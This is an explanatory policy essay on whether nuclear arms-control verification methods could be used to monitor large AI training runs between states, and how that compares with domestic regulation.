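Smuggling is a bigger problem for an export ban, which fails if the chips arrive, than for monitoring. Monitoring fails only if someone secretly gathers thousands of chips and uses them for months. Uranium controls also had gaps, as Iraq's secret enrichment showed.

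The objection that algorithms are becoming more efficient is harder to answer. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, it will need only 1,250 in three years, and a rule with a 10,000-chip threshold will no longer cover it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that no agreement can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that others can prepare defences before similar capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than non-proliferation and much more realistic.

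### Gradual advantages

Even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. An essay in AI Frontiers argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well it works and how widely people use it. The essay accepts that a future superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, but calls the idea unproven.

This is a fair criticism of using the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, because that treaty is meant to keep most countries from having any nuclear weapons. It is a weaker objection to comparisons with New START, because both parties already had thousands of warheads and agreed to limit the number.

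A gradual advantage might make agreement easier. Daley thinks the United States and China could plausibly agree to warn each other about large training runs if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country expects a decisive advantage, it has little reason to warn its rival.

Choosing a limit is still harder for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA can say that 8 kg of plutonium is roughly enough for a bomb, but nobody can name an amount of computing power that is enough for a catastrophe. Any threshold for AI is therefore partly arbitrary and will need frequent revision.

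### Private companies and disagreement about the danger

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but companies lead in AI. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear governance also rested on a fear that everyone could understand after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They found "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk, and worried that talk of such a risk distracted people from harm AI was already doing.

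Röhrlich considers the story about Hiroshima too simple. Several people involved in early nuclear policy doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading, and the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to build. One researcher in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. That suggests a shared interest can matter more than a shock, though AI may not have produced such an interest yet.

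The evidence has also changed since 2023. OpenAI's agents have broken into a real company, and GPT-6 Astra has broken into a well-defended simulated network. Neither case shows that AI could wipe out humanity, but a system can be high-risk without being able to do that.

Private ownership of AI is less of an obstacle than it seems. Inspectors already visit commercial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

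Koonin's more serious worry is that democracies will follow an AI agreement openly while authoritarian states treat it as optional. The Soviet germ programme supports him, but it is stronger evidence against agreements without inspections than against agreements in general.

### Software that anyone can copy

The hardest of these questions is whether inspections of AI could work at all. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can measure, while software is intangible. Someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Klyman and Piliero add that once a developer releases a model openly, others can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further.

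Koonin makes this argument most forcefully. The IAEA can exist because its inspectors have buildings to visit and materials to count. He ranks nuclear weapons as the easiest to detect, biological weapons as harder and AI as the hardest. Companies that make DNA to order can at least screen for dangerous sequences, but anyone with a credit card and a cloud account can start training an AI model. From outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks like running a weather forecast.

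He is right about copying and about small models. An inspector who verified every training run would still learn nothing about a stolen copy on someone's server. But his description fits the largest training runs badly, because they take thousands of chips, often far more, in buildings that need large amounts of electricity and cooling. Many of these buildings are visible by satellite, though it is hard to tell from outside what the chips are doing.

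According to Hatz's summary, Baker argued in a 2023 study of nuclear treaties that governments could make verification for AI about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and developed the methods early.

### Why proof can cost too much

Data centres are hard to inspect partly for political reasons. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who ask why arms control is so rare. A state wants enough access to tell whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis, so even a compliant rival has reason to refuse.

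A simplified version of the problem has two conditions. Let d be the chance that a given kind of access detects a violation, and s the cost to the inspected state of the secrets it exposes. Suppose the inspecting state insists on a detection chance of at least D, and the agreement is worth B to the inspected state. They can agree only if some kind of access satisfies both

d ≥ D and s ≤ B.

Suppose two states will accept an agreement only if inspections detect at least 50% of violations and reveal no more than 10 units of sensitive information, where the units are arbitrary. Counting chips reveals only 2 units but detects 20% of violations, which is too few. Reading all the training records detects 70% but reveals 25 units, which is too much. With only these two methods, the states may fail to reach an agreement even if both want one. A method that detected 60% of violations and revealed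 8 units would make an agreement possible.

New START had a method of this kind, because inspectors could count covered warheads without seeing their design.

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain that inspection is hardest when lawful and unlawful work look alike and take place together. A missile silo is easier to inspect because it stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter is harder because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets.

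AI falls between these cases. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a missile base, but the same chips may run a chatbot one day and an intelligence agency's software the next. Records that show whether a training run stayed under a limit could also reveal how a company trains its models or how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. AI tools that can spot a forbidden training run in power readings can also use those readings to work out a laboratory's schedule, so improving detection also exposes more sensitive information. A state that fears this exposure will hand over less data, and its rival will then become more suspicious and demand more.

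Engineers also cannot determine how much certainty about compliance is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but difficult and risky. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

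Daley's main remedy is to separate the answer inspectors need from the rest of the data, and to let the inspected side confirm what the inspectors collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of the other data in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works across a whole agreement against a determined state.

### A limit on training runs, step by step

Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and could not carry out such a run without monitoring. Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed public plan for checking a rule like this. Their RAND working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it is based on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

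States and companies would first declare their large groups of chips and what they had used them for, including each model's weights, training data and code. Software or secure hardware would keep these declarations confidential. Baker and colleagues developed four questions by adapting a framework that the IAEA uses.

| Question | How to check | How a cheat might succeed | What is still missing |
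| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the declared run described truthfully? | Trusted computers repeat random parts of the training and compare results | Invent a training record that passes the comparison | Tests that reliably catch invented records |
| Does the run follow the rules? | Calculate its computation from the model's design and data, and test the model for dangerous abilities | Stay under the limit by using a more efficient method | Better tests, and a limit that keeps pace with research |
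| Did the declared data centres do anything else? | Use power sensors and network devices to see whether the declared work explains all the activity | Hide the extra work within the measurement error | Suitable devices, possibly millions of them, and good estimates of normal power use |
| Are there undeclared data centres? | Track chips from the factory, and use satellites, inspections and intelligence | Use older, untracked chips or build underground | A reliable way to trace chips already in circulation |

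The first three questions concern what a party has declared, so they need level 4 checks on the six-level scale. The fourth needs level 5 because it concerns what a party has not declared. Inspectors in Iraq learned this distinction too late, and the nuclear comparison has directly shaped this part of the design.

Six sources of evidence, which Baker and colleagues call layers, would help to answer these questions:

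- security features inside AI chips that record what each chip has run
- devices that sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use, along with computers that repeat parts of the training
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with employees
- each state's own intelligence services.

Any one layer, if complete, should be enough to answer all four questions. Using several layers would make up for the weaknesses of each.

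A cheat needs to get past only one check, however, and will choose the easiest. If the four checks would detect a violation 90%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, the chance of detection is close to 20%. Spending money to raise the first figure to 99% would barely improve it.

Layers work the other way, because each gives another chance to answer the same question. Suppose whistleblowers would expose a hidden data centre 30% of the time, interviews 20% and spies 40%. If these chances are independent, at least one of them succeeds with probability

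1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 66%.

The three are probably not independent, since a state could weaken all of them by using a small, closely watched team. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet. But as AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project may need far fewer people.

Measurement error can also hide cheating. If a declared site has 100,000 chips and sensors can account for their work to within 5%, about 5,000 chips could be doing undeclared work. Chips are easy to count, unlike the powders in a nuclear plant, but a correct count doesn't show what the chips are doing.

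Finding a hidden site would require very accurate tracking. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so a secret cluster of 8,000 chips would be about 0.2% of that year's shipments.

Daley points out that an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model can only report it. Monitoring would therefore have to work during training, and the parties would need to agree beforehand how to respond to a violation. The limit would also leave out the computing power that models use to answer questions, as the threshold in California's SB 53 does.

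### What exists today

Most of the technology needed for such an agreement does not exist or has not faced serious attack. Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a test on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. According to Intel, 55 flaws were disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security features. Some flaws can't be fixed once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

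Separate sensors avoid some of these problems because technicians could attach them to existing chips, but measurements taken outside a chip would give only indirect evidence of what it was doing. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new hardware, so they could start soonest, but their reliability is uncertain.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from harsher assumptions: developers can spread a training run across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for work they will not show anyone.

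Its main design relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from a file. The code does not reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can use the code to check that it has not changed. During training, the developer's hardware would produce commitments for its data and code. The developer would later send the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would check the originals against the commitments, run the other side's secret tests, and release only the results. This would keep sensitive details hidden during inspection, as the covers on warheads did under New START.

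Harack and colleagues also discuss a cruder way to limit large models. States could agree to connect chips only in fixed sets, which would make very large models slower and more expensive to train. Inspectors could check the arrangement without learning what the chips were running. However, the restriction would also slow harmless work, and it could discourage large models but not ban them.

They conclude that states cannot verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort, counted from when that effort begins. The two reports are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, contributed to both.

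Koonin is therefore roughly right about the present but too pessimistic about what is possible. Inspectors can examine a large training run, even if they don't yet have the tools to do it well. He favours narrow agreements on subjects such as autonomous weapons and AI that helps design biological weapons, but this is less practical than it sounds. The harm is easier to define in those cases, but a small model on ordinary hardware might be enough to cause it. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain much harder to verify than rules on data centres.

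### A government and its own companies

The best objection to using arms control as a model for domestic rules is that no higher authority can compel the sovereign states that sign treaties. North Korea could respond to a demand for inspections by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a company in California can't withdraw from state law. Most critics of the nuclear analogy suggest other models.

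AI Frontiers recommends bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis also like the FDA's approach, and propose releasing AI products in stages with audits and risk assessments. Several works in Hatz's review compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. Nuclear plant operators must show that certain risks are below a set level. They are also legally liable for accidents, often up to a limit and with compulsory insurance.

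None of these models supports voluntary self-reporting. A drug company runs its own trials, much as an AI developer runs its own safety tests, but the FDA reviews the evidence and can refuse to approve the drug. An airline keeps its own maintenance records, and a regulator can ground its planes.

Koonin thinks FDA-style regulation is a poor fit for AI because a medicine has a fixed composition, while a general-purpose model can do many different things. He prefers something closer to bank supervision, in which developers would have to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and a government body could read them in confidence and demand changes. He opposes approval before release and warns that badly designed paperwork becomes "compliance theater". Still, although he is one of the strongest critics of international AI inspections, he wants more compulsory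 domestic disclosure than most US developers now face.

The conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets is also less severe within a country than between countries. A company may fear that a regulator will leak its methods to competitors, but it doesn't expect its own government to use them to plan a military attack. Inspectors can interview staff and read internal documents without waiting for new chips. A domestic regulator could therefore begin with ordinary audits and leave neutral data centres for international agreements.

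Its reach is limited, as Koonin points out. Banks depend on a charter and access to the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad. Moving would be costly, though, and the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A company that published its model's weights before leaving would be harder to deal with, because no regulator could recover all the copies.
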